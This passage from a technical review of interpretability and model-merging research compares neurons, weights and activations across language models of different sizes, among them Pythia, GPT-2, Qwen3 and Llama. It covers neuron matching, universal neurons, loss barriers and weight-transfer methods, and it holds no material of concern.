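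A few features kept a specific function after the transfer. Two *entropy features* in GPT-2 small have directions that are large and lie mostly where the output layer barely responds, so they affect the model's confidence more than its choice of token. The transferred features kept both properties. Another feature makes an attention head (the part of a layer that draws information from other tokens) attend more to the first token of the text, which in effect switches the head off. It did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also had the opposite effect on other attention there. These three features were hand-picked, so they show that a stitch can preserve a feature's role, but not how often it does.

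## Matching individual neurons by permutation

The features of a sparse autoencoder depend partly on the autoencoder's training run. Neurons don't have this problem, because each one is a number that the MLP computes for every token. They are also the only coordinates in a transformer that can be reordered, but not mixed, without changing the model's output, so a neuron in a small model could have an identifiable counterpart in a larger one.

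### The assignment problem

Neurons can be matched by running both models on the same tokens and correlating every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. The result is a matrix C, where C(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i of the small model and neuron j of the large one. A one-to-one matching π assigns each neuron i a different partner π(i), and the best matching maximizes the total correlation Σᵢ C(i, π(i)). Verma, Murray and Duh (2025), in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, credit the method to Li and colleagues, who introduced it in 2015. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Li and colleagues found that separately trained image networks learn some individually similar features, as well as shared subspaces whose axes differ between networks.

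Suppose the small model has two neurons, A and B, and the large model has three.

| | Large neuron 1 | Large neuron 2 | Large neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neuron A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Small neuron B | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If we match the highest-scoring pair first, we match A to neuron 1. B's best remaining match is then neuron 3, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Matching A to neuron 2 instead lowers A's score by only 0.1 and leaves neuron 1 for B. The total is then 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65, the highest possible, and neuron 3 stays unmatched.

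With thousands of neurons there are far too many matchings to try, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. In effect, it subtracts an amount from each large-model neuron's scores so that no two small-model neurons score highest with the same partner. In the example, subtracting 0.3 from neuron 1's scores is enough. A's score with neuron 1 falls to 0.6, below its 0.8 with neuron 2, while B's falls to 0.55, still higher than its score with either alternative.

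Matching neurons can require little data. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, found the same matching between two image classifiers whether they used 2500, 5000 or 10,000 images. They matched neurons to find low-loss paths between two networks' weights. For this purpose, correlating activations after the nonlinearity worked better than comparing distances between activations before it.

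The algorithm always returns a matching, even for unrelated networks, so its total means little without a baseline.

### When one model has more neurons

Pythia 410M has 4096 neurons in each layer and the 1.4B model has 8192. The simplest approach is *partial matching*, which gives every small-model neuron its own partner and ignores the leftover neurons in the large model. In the example, this gives an average correlation of 1.65/2, or 0.825.

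Partial matching favours wide networks because they offer more candidates. Khosla and Williams show that it fails on the same six-neuron example as letting each neuron choose freely. Their soft matching distance avoids this by requiring every neuron on both sides to take part. If the networks have N_x and N_y neurons, with activations xᵢ and yⱼ over all inputs, the distance is

d = √( min_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

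The transport plan P has no negative entries, each row sums to 1/N_x, and each column sums to 1/N_y. P also maximises the average correlation Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ C(i, j) if every neuron's activation vector has mean zero and length 1.

In the example, A and B each have a weight of 1/2 to distribute, and each large neuron must receive 1/3. The best plan sends 1/3 from A to neuron 2, 1/3 from B to neuron 3, and the remaining 1/6 from each to neuron 1. The average correlation is about 0.66, below 0.825, because the plan must now match neuron 3 even though no small neuron resembles it.

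When the networks have the same number of neurons, N, the allowed plans form a convex shape whose corners are the permutation matrices divided by N. A linear objective always reaches its best value at a corner, so soft matching reduces to the ordinary assignment problem, and the distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √N. A layer of Pythia 1.4B has 8,192 neurons, exactly twice the 4,096 in a layer of the 410M model, so by a similar argument some best plan gives each neuron in the smaller model two whole partners. The 6.9B and 12B models have 16,384 and 20,480 neurons per layer, so matching them requires splitting some neurons.

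Partial and soft matching can give very different scores for two sizes of one family. If the large model contained a copy of every small-model neuron and an equal number of unrelated new ones, partial matching would score 1 and soft matching only 0.5. Partial matching is therefore better for testing whether the small model's neurons recur in the large one, provided that a baseline accounts for the large model's extra candidate neurons.

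Khosla and Williams tested whether the axes of two networks correspond by gradually rotating one image network's activations and recomputing the soft matching score. The score should have stayed about the same if the axes were arbitrary, but it fell steadily, even between networks with different architectures or different training images. Single neurons in these networks therefore correspond better than chance, though far from perfectly.

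### Universal neurons

An early study of neurons in language models, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, on the hypothesis that important neurons recur. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, added a rotated baseline. They compared five training runs of the same model, which differed only in their random seed, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one run, they did the following:

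1. Find its highest correlation with any neuron in another run, in any layer.
2. Multiply the activations in each layer of the other run by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them, and find the highest correlation with the resulting coordinates.
3. Subtract the second correlation from the first, and average the difference over the other four runs.

They called a neuron *universal* if this excess correlation was above 0.5. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 qualifies if its baseline is 0.2, but not if its baseline is 0.6, because random mixtures of neurons then track it almost as well.

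| Model | MLP neurons | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| Pythia 160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but leave the question open. Size can't explain all of the variation between models, because GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M have the same number of neurons but very different shares of universal ones.

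The universal neurons usually have a clear meaning. Many respond to one word or part of a word. Others respond to a comma in the previous position, to the position in the text, or to medical writing. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected if each tracks a single feature. Their closest matches tend to be at a similar depth.

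Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons that respond to the token marking the start of a text. Their test allows several neurons to share a partner, but a one-to-one matching does not. If one model has three near-copies of a neuron and the other has one, two of the copies will go unmatched or get a poor partner, even though both models detect the same thing.

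In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.74% a quarter of the way through training, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters. Over 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. These shares are not directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues applied the cutoff to each pair of models separately. The share also depends heavily on the cutoff. At the last checkpoint, 11.33% of neurons passed a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% passed one of 0.6.

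Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. The effect was largest in the first layer, where many universal neurons identify the current word. The researchers report that removing all the non-universal neurons had little effect, but these make up about 94% of the total, and a model could hardly work without them. The control group probably included only some of them, and it may not have matched the universal group in size.

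Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran a better-controlled version on Pythia 160M. They removed the 2672 neurons that had a counterpart in GPT-2, about 7% of the total. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen other neurons from the same layers, repeating this with five random selections. Removing the neurons with counterparts did much more damage, so recurring neurons seem to be unusually important.

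### How the share changes with size

Dravid and colleagues instead matched two neurons if each was the other's most correlated neuron anywhere in the other model. In the worked example, only neurons A and 1 match. Neuron B also correlates most strongly with neuron 1, but neuron 1 correlates more strongly with A.

They applied this rule to two training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes.

| Pythia model | MLP neurons | Matching neurons | Share |
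|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of matches grows roughly as N^0.68, where N is the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons therefore gives about 60% more matches, but the share of neurons that match falls by about a fifth. Untrained models had between 51 and 143 matches with no clear trend, so the larger pool of candidates doesn't explain the growth. Comparisons between Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, up to about 30 billion parameters, gave exponents between 0.5 and 0.7.

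The share for Pythia 160M is almost seven times the 1.26% that Gurnee and colleagues found, probably mainly because the mutual rule sets no minimum correlation and so counts weak matches too. The decline with size is therefore better established than any particular percentage.

These comparisons all involve models of the same or nearly the same size. No study seems to have measured how many MLP neurons in one member of a language model family have a counterpart in a larger member. Shah and Khosla came closest with their transport plans between sizes of Llama and Qwen2.5, but they averaged activations over whole prompts and scored how well layers predicted each other, not how many neurons matched.

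Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed because they considered it the smallest possible change, so the similarity they measured would be a rough upper bound for larger changes. This bound applies only indirectly to changes in model size, and it may not hold equally in both directions. Even if every neuron in Pythia 160M had a perfect match in Pythia 410M, a one-to-one matching would cover only 37.5% of the larger model's neurons.

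### Why mixed neurons fail to match

Dravid and colleagues attribute the low shares to superposition. A neuron devoted to one common feature should look much the same in any model that learns the feature, but a neuron that responds to several features can mix them differently from one training run to the next.

Suppose a shared feature accounts for a fraction p of a neuron's variance in one model and a fraction q in the other, and the rest of the two neurons' variance is unrelated. Their correlation is then √(pq), which is equivalent to the formula Dravid and colleagues derive. If p and q are both 0.9, the correlation is 0.9. If each neuron's variance is split equally among four features and only one of them is shared, the correlation is 0.25.

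The formula also applies to models of different sizes. If a feature accounts for half of a neuron's variance in a small model and 80% in a large one, the correlation between the two neurons is about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for two small models. A small model's neurons could therefore match a larger model's neurons better than those of another small model.

To explain the growth in matches, Dravid and colleagues assume that a model has more features than neurons and a limited capacity for isolating them. Let s_r be the ratio of signal to interference for the r-th most important feature, and let the feature's importance be proportional to r^(−β), with β > 1. The model maximises

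Σ_r r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

for some constant κ. The logarithm means that making an already clean neuron cleaner brings less and less benefit. The solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The number of features clean enough to match then grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N. An exponent of 0.68 corresponds to a β of about 1.5. Since β isn't measured independently, the fit shows that the explanation is consistent with the counts, not that it is correct.

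The theory also predicts that the matching neurons become more selective in larger models while the rest still respond to a mix of features, and the measurements are consistent with this. One matching neuron in Pythia 6.9B separated JavaScript from five other programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, which had also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09.

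In larger models, the matching neurons also respond more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics. Some features of this text may be too rare to have their own neurons in a small model. If so, we would expect a larger share of the small model's neurons to have counterparts in the large model than the reverse.

### When linear agreement would force neurons to match

The low shares seem to conflict with a theorem by Yamins and Nayebi. If affine maps relate two networks' activations exactly and without losing information, both just before a nonlinearity and just before the next one, then the neurons in between must match, provided that the task uses them. With ReLU, a neuron counts as used if its input is positive on some examples and negative on others, and the next layer uses its output. If no network of that design can solve the task equally well with fewer than m used neurons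 in the layer, at least m of the first network's N neurons must have counterparts in the second.

The networks can differ in width, but a map from more neurons to fewer generally loses information. Between two sizes of a family, the theorem therefore requires an exact map from the small model to the large one, which is the harder direction, as the upward stitches showed. If such a map existed, every used neuron in the large model would have to duplicate one in the small model, up to scale, so the large model would have gained nothing from its extra neurons in that layer.

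Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for imperfect maps:

share of neurons that match ≥ m/N − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²N)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the root-mean-square errors of the two maps, and W is the second network's weight matrix between the two layers. The constant κ (unrelated to the one above) depends on how closely the neurons have to match, and nobody has calculated it for a real language model. If the errors are large enough, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing, so Yenugula's R² of 0.844 can't be turned into a number of matching neurons.

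It is also unclear how large m is. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m may be a moderate or high share of N in language models, because adding capacity continues to lower the loss. But this shows only that extra neurons are useful, not that the task requires nearly all of them. The near-duplicates that Gurnee and colleagues found suggest that some neurons are redundant.

By a further theorem, agreement at the final layer almost always spreads back through the earlier ones in networks without redundant neurons. Two sizes of one family don't exactly meet the condition of final-layer agreement either, since the larger model usually predicts text better. For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that the argument applies to MLP neurons and attention heads but not to the coordinates of the residual stream. Their main proofs cover ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and they expect similar results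 for GELU, which Pythia and GPT-2 use.

The theorem doesn't require each neuron to represent only one feature, so neurons that mix features would also have to match if the maps were exact. But different mixtures make the maps inexact. For example, with four independent features of equal variance, f₁ to f₄, one model's two neurons might compute f₁ + f₂ and f₃ + f₄, while the other's compute f₁ + f₃ and f₂ + f₄. Every neuron then correlates at 0.5 with both neurons in the other model, so neither pairing is better. The best linear map between the models also explains only half the variance. This doesn't violate the theorem, because no exact map exists.

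This may be why language models can have good linear maps between their residual streams but few matching neurons. Yamins and Nayebi describe a similar pattern that Thobani and colleagues (2025) found in image networks trained from different seeds. Linear maps between the networks fit well before each nonlinearity, much worse just after it, and well again after the next linear step. If language models behave the same way, a good linear fit between two sizes' residual streams is weak evidence that the neurons in between match.

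## Aligning the weights of models of different size

If the neurons of two networks correspond, we should be able to reorder one network's neurons so that its weights resemble the other's. This is a stricter test than comparing activations, because the connections between neurons must match too. Researchers usually test this by averaging the two sets of weights and checking whether the averaged network still works.

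### Loss barriers and weight matching

Averaging weights fails when two networks have the same neurons in different orders. For example, one network might compute ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) with two neurons. The first takes x₁ as input and has an outgoing weight of 1, and the second takes x₂ and has an outgoing weight of −1. Another network computes the same function with its neurons in the opposite order, so its outgoing weights are −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks gives outgoing weights of 0, so the output is always 0. If we swap the neurons of one network before averaging, the two networks have identical weights, and their average computes the same function as before.

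The *loss barrier* measures the damage. For two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B, it is the largest value, over all λ from 0 to 1, of

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

where L is the loss. A barrier of zero means that every network on the straight line between the two is at least as good as the endpoints would lead us to expect. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses instead, which assumes that the losses are about equal. Two sizes of a language model don't meet that assumption. Pythia 70M and 160M had losses of 3.60 and 3.14 in the stitching experiments, so the simpler formula would give a barrier of at least 0.23 even for a perfectly straight path.

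The main method in *Git Re-Basin* is *weight matching*, which needs no data. It looks for a permutation P of each hidden layer in network B that maximises

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + …

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Each P appears in two terms because it reorders both the incoming and the outgoing weights of a layer. With three or more weight matrices, finding the best set of permutations is NP-hard. But if all the permutations except one are fixed, the remaining one is an ordinary assignment problem. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore solve for one layer at a time and repeat until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.

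On small image datasets, weight matching removed the barrier between separately trained networks if they were wide enough. It failed for a ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, at its normal width, but succeeded when the network was 32 times as wide. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, it cut the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that the failures in thin networks occur because the search misses good permutations or because thin networks are related by something other than a permutation. A failed search doesn't show which explanation is right, because even a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orderings of its neurons, too many to check them all.

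A later result complicates the role of width. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide image classifiers without reordering anything. After they rescaled the averaged network's outputs by one constant, the barriers were only 0.087 for ResNet-20 and 0.066 for VGG-11. With weight matching, the barriers were 0.173 and 0.177, although the results varied a lot between pairs of networks.

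According to Ito and colleagues, each wide network uses only a few of its available directions, and two networks rarely use the same ones. The average then contains both networks side by side, each with its signal halved at every layer. Its output resembles a scaled-down combination of the two networks' outputs, and the constant restores its size. The effect depended on strong weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero during training. When they weakened the penalty, large barriers returned.

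A low loss barrier doesn't prove that the neurons of two networks correspond, since it can also arise when the networks barely interact. The evidence for this other explanation comes only from wide image classifiers, and averaging the weights of the language models tested so far gives very bad results without first matching their neurons.

### What can change without changing the model

Besides reordering, transformers allow changes to their weights that leave the output exactly the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes that do this, which differ from one part of the model to another.

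| Part | Allowed change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Reordering | The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately |
| Attention heads | Reordering | The layer adds up the heads' outputs |
| Inside a head | Any invertible map | Only products of weight matrices matter |
| Residual stream | One rotation for the whole model | Normalisation depends only on the vector's length |

An attention head compares tokens by turning each one into a *query* and a *key* with the matrices W_Q and W_K. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much one token draws on another, and it depends on the two matrices only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible M, therefore leaves the dot products unchanged. The matrices that produce a head's output can be changed in the same way without affecting that output. Weight matching for transformers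 avoids this ambiguity by comparing the products instead of the separate matrices.

Pythia allows less freedom here because it uses rotary position encoding. This method groups some of the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A map M that mixed coordinates from different pairs would combine different rotation rates, so the scores would change.

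LayerNorm seems to restrict how the residual stream can be rotated, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each one by a learned gain. Theus and colleagues fold both steps into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves plain RMSNorm, so the stream can then be rotated freely. The rotation has to be the same at every layer, since all layers read from and write to the same stream.

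The same method works between models of different widths. A matrix with 512 rows and 256 perpendicular columns of length 1 maps a 256-dimensional residual stream into 512 dimensions without changing the length of any vector. The root mean square that RMSNorm divides by becomes smaller by a factor of √2, because the same sum of squares is averaged over twice as many coordinates. The next weight matrix can absorb that factor, so every narrow transformer has a counterpart with a wider stream that computes exactly the same function. An attention head can also be split into two copies, with output weights scaled by α and 1 − α.

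### Averaging two transformers

Theus and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style language models with 6 layers and a width of 512. They also trained pairs of vision transformers with a width of 256 on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. Their best method, *learned matching*, starts from weight matching and then adjusts the permutations and the rotation by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two models. The table gives the loss barriers.

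| Method | GPT-2-style models | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.35 | 1.69 |
| Activation matching | 4.04 | 1.27 |
| Weight matching | 1.57 | 0.36 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Learned matching | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Allowing the residual stream to rotate lowered the learned barrier from 1.58 to 0.41 in the language models. This fits the view that residual coordinates are mostly arbitrary, so one model's coordinates are mixtures of the other's. The learned solutions had almost the same permutations of neurons and heads as weight matching, and nearly all of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

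A barrier of 0.41 is still substantial, since it multiplies perplexity by about 1.5, compared with 4.8 for weight matching and 77 for plain averaging. The two language models are also the same size and differ only in their training runs, so these figures are not direct evidence about a small and a large member of a family.

Theus and colleagues tested alignment across widths with vision transformers of widths 256 and 512. They widened the small model and measured the loss along the straight line between its weights and the large model's. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, even with learned matching. They describe the path as zero-loss once the mixture is weighted towards the larger model. But a barrier is measured along the whole line, and staying close to the large model is an easier test because small changes to a trained network often do little harm.

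The experiment shows that one can place models of different widths in a common weight space and that mixtures along part of the line between them work. It doesn't show that the small model's solution is contained in the large model's. Nor would it help anyone build a better small model, since every mixture has the large model's width.

### Predicting Pythia 410M's weights from the 1.4B model

Yenugula compared the weights of two sizes of a language model directly, using the same Pythia pair as for activations, 1.4B and 410M.

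The token embeddings are the easiest weights to compare, because both models have one row for every token in the same vocabulary. Yenugula fitted a linear map from the 1.4B model's rows to the 410M model's on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. The map explained 25% of the variance for the input embeddings and 39% for the output embeddings, compared with 84% for activations. Rotations explained 17% and 24%, respectively.

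Some of this gap could come from rare tokens. The embedding test counts every token in the vocabulary equally, while common tokens dominate activations from real text. Rare tokens appear too seldom in training for a model to learn much about them, so their embedding rows may keep much of their random initialization. Weighting the tokens by frequency would show how much this matters.

The other matrices have no common axis like the vocabulary. For each type of matrix, such as the query matrices, Yenugula fitted a single pair of matrices A and B across all 24 layers to make A W_1.4B Bᵀ as close as possible to W_410M. The relative errors ranged from 0.66 for queries to 0.80 for values. Yenugula concludes that one shared linear map explains at most about 30% of the variance in the weights.

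That percentage could be too low or too high. It is roughly right if the errors are ratios of squared Frobenius norms. If they are ratios of unsquared norms, as the usual meaning of "relative Frobenius error" suggests, they must be squared first, and the explained share becomes 35 to 57%. The percentage could be too high because the fit has many adjustable coefficients and is scored on the same weights it was fitted to. For the MLP matrices, A alone has 8192 coefficients for each row of the target, which has 24 × 1024 entries across the layers, so A could explain a third of the variance even if the two models' weights were unrelated.

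The order of MLP neurons is arbitrary within each layer, so even if every neuron in the 410M model had an exact partner in the 1.4B model, each of the 24 layers would need its own permutation. Sharing a single A across layers also rules out this correspondence, although it is the one we would most expect. The result shows that no common formula turns the larger model's weights into the smaller model's, which is weaker than showing that the models have no matching neurons. A fairer test would let each layer have its own permutation and share only the rotation of the residual stream, as in weight matching for transformers.

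### Why projecting the weights fails

Yenugula also tried to build a 410M-shaped model from the 1.4B weights without using the real 410M model. The method replaces each matrix W with P_out W P_inᵀ, where the P matrices compress each space onto its main directions. These directions are the principal components of the activations for the residual stream, and are computed from the weights for heads and MLPs.

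The projected weights had relative errors between 1.39 and 1.72 against the real 410M weights, worse than the error of 1 from guessing zero everywhere. These errors alone don't show that the projection failed, because two copies of one network with their neurons in different orders would differ by about 1.41 times their norm, as would two unrelated matrices of equal norm.

The projected model's behaviour is better evidence. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the real 410M model has a perplexity of 15.6, and a randomly initialised one about 66,000. The projected model did worse than the randomly initialised one, with a perplexity of 181,242 using the real 410M model's LayerNorm settings and about 10¹³ using the 1.4B model's. To check the code, Yenugula took the 1.4B model apart and rebuilt it without projection, and its outputs were exactly the same.

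The projection breaks four parts of the computation:

- **Rotary pairs.** Mixing query and key coordinates combines pairs that rotate at different rates, which distorts the information about position.
- **Heads.** Compressing 2048 head coordinates to 1024 all at once blends different heads, although each head attends to different tokens.
- **GELU.** The projection mixes MLP neurons, which the nonlinearity allows one only to reorder.
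- **LayerNorm.** Each gain belongs to one coordinate. Once the coordinates are mixed, no set of separate gains has the same effect.

LayerNorm caused most of the immediate damage. Setting all the gains to 1 and the biases to 0 lowered the perplexity from 181,242 to 12,323. Folding the gains into the next matrix before rotating the stream would avoid this problem. Yenugula notes that SliceGPT (2024), an earlier compression method, rotates the residual stream of a trained model and then deletes coordinates. Mixing the stream therefore doesn't ruin a model by itself. The experiments don't separate the effects of the other three parts.

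### Looking for a pattern in what is left

Even when a linear map fits poorly, its error may be regular enough for a second model to learn to correct. Yenugula trained a linear predictor and a small neural network to predict the residual, Δ = W_410M − A W_1.4B Bᵀ, using patches of the weights from 18 layers, and tested them on the other 6. Neither did better than predicting zero. Predictors trained on this pair of models also failed on the residuals between Pythia 410M and 160M.

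Two other tests gave similar results. The residuals of different layers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.0002 in magnitude, no different from shuffled residuals. Their effective rank, which measures how many directions they spread over, was 3 to 6% lower than for shuffled residuals. They therefore aren't pure noise, but this structure didn't help the predictors.

These tests would miss a correspondence that changes from layer to layer. Neurons have no common order across layers, so what a predictor learns about row 7 of an MLP matrix in one layer doesn't apply to row 7 in another. The null result rules out a simple correction that works at every layer, but the models' neurons could still match up one layer at a time.

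### Keeping whole coordinates

*Selection*, the alternative to mixing, keeps some of the large model's coordinates intact and deletes the others. Yenugula went from 1.4B to 410M by keeping the 1024 residual coordinates whose activations varied most, half of the MLP neurons in each layer, and half of the coordinates in each head. Yenugula kept rotary pairs together and took every second pair, which gave exactly the rotation rates the smaller model uses.

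Two repairs can follow. A *re-fit* adjusts the matrices that read from the neurons and heads, so that the survivors stand in for the deleted ones. If M is the original matrix, K is the set of kept coordinates and Σ holds the average products of pairs of activations, the new matrix is

M′ = M Σ_{:,K}(Σ_{K,K} + γI)⁻¹

where γ is a small ridge penalty. For instance, if a deleted neuron always had half the activation of a kept one, the re-fit would add half of its outgoing weights to those of the kept neuron. It recovers only what the kept neurons can predict linearly. It also can't repair matrices that read through a normalisation layer, because deleting coordinates changes the normalisation itself. For these, the second repair, *rescaling*, multiplies the weights by √(2048/1024), or about 1.41, to make up for the missing inputs.

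Yenugula then trained every version on the same 30 million tokens and repeated the selection experiments on Qwen3 1.7B and 0.6B, which have the same depth. The table gives perplexities from one training run each. "Active neurons" means choosing MLP neurons by how strongly they contribute on real text instead of by the size of their weights. In Pythia, it also means choosing coordinates within heads this way.

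| Starting weights | Pythia, before training | Pythia, after | Qwen3, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 66,000 | 1519 | 1184 |
| Dense projection, neutral LayerNorm | 12,323 | 1055 | not run |
| Selection | 11,509 | 356 | 139 |
| Selection, re-fit | 9664 | 114 | 89 |
| Selection, rescaled | 61,912 | 86 | 113 |
| Selection, re-fit and rescaled | 18,459 | 83 | 83 |
| The same, keeping active neurons | not reported | 82 | 52 |

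Projection and selection initially produce almost equally bad models, but after the same training the projected model's perplexity is three times that of the selected model. The scrambled structure mainly makes the model harder to train. Perplexity before training is also a poor predictor of the outcome. Rescaling makes the Pythia model much worse before training but much better afterwards. Yenugula attributes this to giving the optimiser weights of a suitable size.

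Re-fitting helps most in Pythia, while the choice of neurons helps most in Qwen3, where re-fitting adds almost nothing once the active neurons are kept. Yenugula attributes this difference to how unevenly the models use their neurons. In Qwen3 a few neurons carry much of the signal, so deleting the wrong ones does a lot of damage. Pythia uses its neurons more equally, so any half is nearly as good as any other. The Qwen3 runs support selection as a starting point, but the evidence that dense projection fails comes only from Pythia.

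The training budgets are tiny, as thirty million tokens is 0.01% of what Pythia was trained on. After a billion tokens, the best Pythia versions reached 40.3, compared with 57.4 from random weights and 15.6 for the real 410M model, and the re-fit no longer made any difference. Going from Pythia 6.9B to 1.4B, in a single run, selection alone reached 874 and rescaling improved this to 572, but adding the re-fit to rescaling worsened it to 1213, not far below the 1413 from random weights. The study is also by one independent researcher, and no other group has repeated it yet.

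Selection is weaker evidence about alignment than about initialisation, because it never uses the separately trained 410M model, and Yenugula doesn't test whether the selected neurons resemble that model's neurons. Neurons selected from a large model can be a good starting point for training even if training the small model separately led to a different solution.

### Merging through activations

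Other methods use activations to decide how to combine models of different sizes. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moves weights from a large model into a small one already adapted to a language or subject. The method runs both models on a small set of texts and matches their coordinates and layers by optimal transport, much as Shah and Khosla did. If Q_in and Q_out are the matchings for the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix W in the large model, the translated weights are, up to scaling, Q_out W Q_inᵀ, averaged over the matched layers. The method blends a share of these, usually 5 to 15%, into the small model, and only for its most active neurons. Optional further training keeps the transferred part frozen.

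In the main test, the source was an 8B Llama 3 model and the target was a 1B Llama model adapted to Malay. The average score over five groups of Malay exam questions rose from 41.7% to 44.5% after merging, and to 46.5% with training added. With both merging and training, the average score on three Thai tests rose from 0.41 to 0.50 out of 1, but the Indonesian average rose only from 38.4% to 39.3%. Merging alone did not improve a medical model.

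The larger model seems to contribute little of this gain. When Cui and colleagues merged in a 1B model instead of the 8B one, the trained result still reached 45.9%, keeping nearly nine tenths of the gain, and a 32B source reached 46.9%. Most of the improvement must come from something other than the source's extra size, such as the training on Malay text, which the unmerged model in these comparisons did not get. Cui and colleagues report that their method also beats ordinary fine-tuning and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Repeating the merge with a shuffled matching would test whether the correspondence between coordinates matters. It may not, because the method matches residual coordinates one by one, and a similar transport method predicted activations very badly in Sudakov and colleagues' layer-matching experiments.

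*Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) maps activations between models instead of moving weights. It starts from the argument by Tan and colleagues (2025) that parameters useful in a large model may have no compatible meaning in a small one. Its method, SemAlign, relies on the vocabulary shared by Llama 2 13B and 7B. SemAlign uses each model's output weights to compute a direction for every token in that model's activation space. It expresses an activation of the 13B model as a mixture of that model's token directions, then rebuilds the same mixture from the 7B model's directions. This gives a linear map from 5120 to 4096 dimensions without any fitting.

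The rebuilt activations are the training targets. Gu and colleagues choose 32 of the 13B model's 40 layers, pair them in order with the 7B model's 32 layers, and train one layer at a time. The loss compares how the layer's updates for different tokens relate to one another, and a second term trains the 7B model's predictions to match the 13B model's. The two baselines, Seeking and LaTen, transfer weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

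| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Code (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 17.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.9 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| 7B with LaTen | 44.4 | 20.5 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| 7B with Seeking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| 7B with SemAlign | 50.3 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 18.8 |

SemAlign brings the 7B model closest to the 13B model overall, but Seeking has the higher average score and wins on two of the four tests. Seeking includes fine-tuning after the transfer, so its results don't isolate the value of the transferred weights. Some of the differences are also small. On HumanEval, SemAlign leads Seeking by about three of 164 problems, in a single run.

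The comparison leaves out ordinary output distillation, although it is the second term of SemAlign's loss. CKA between the layers of the two models looked much the same before and after the procedure, so the layer matching may have changed little. Training the 7B model with only the distillation term would show how much the layer matching adds.

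## What makes models of one family alike: data, width and distillation

Two models of different sizes in one family may have similar representations because they learned from the same text. But if the developer built one from the other, or trained both to imitate a third model, their similarity doesn't show that models of different sizes reach the same representations on their own.

### Shared text and tokenizers

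Models from one family usually have more similar internal representations than models from different families. CKA averaged about 0.6 between Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, but at most 0.11 between families. Because families differ in training text, tokenizer and design, this gap doesn't show which of the three matters most.

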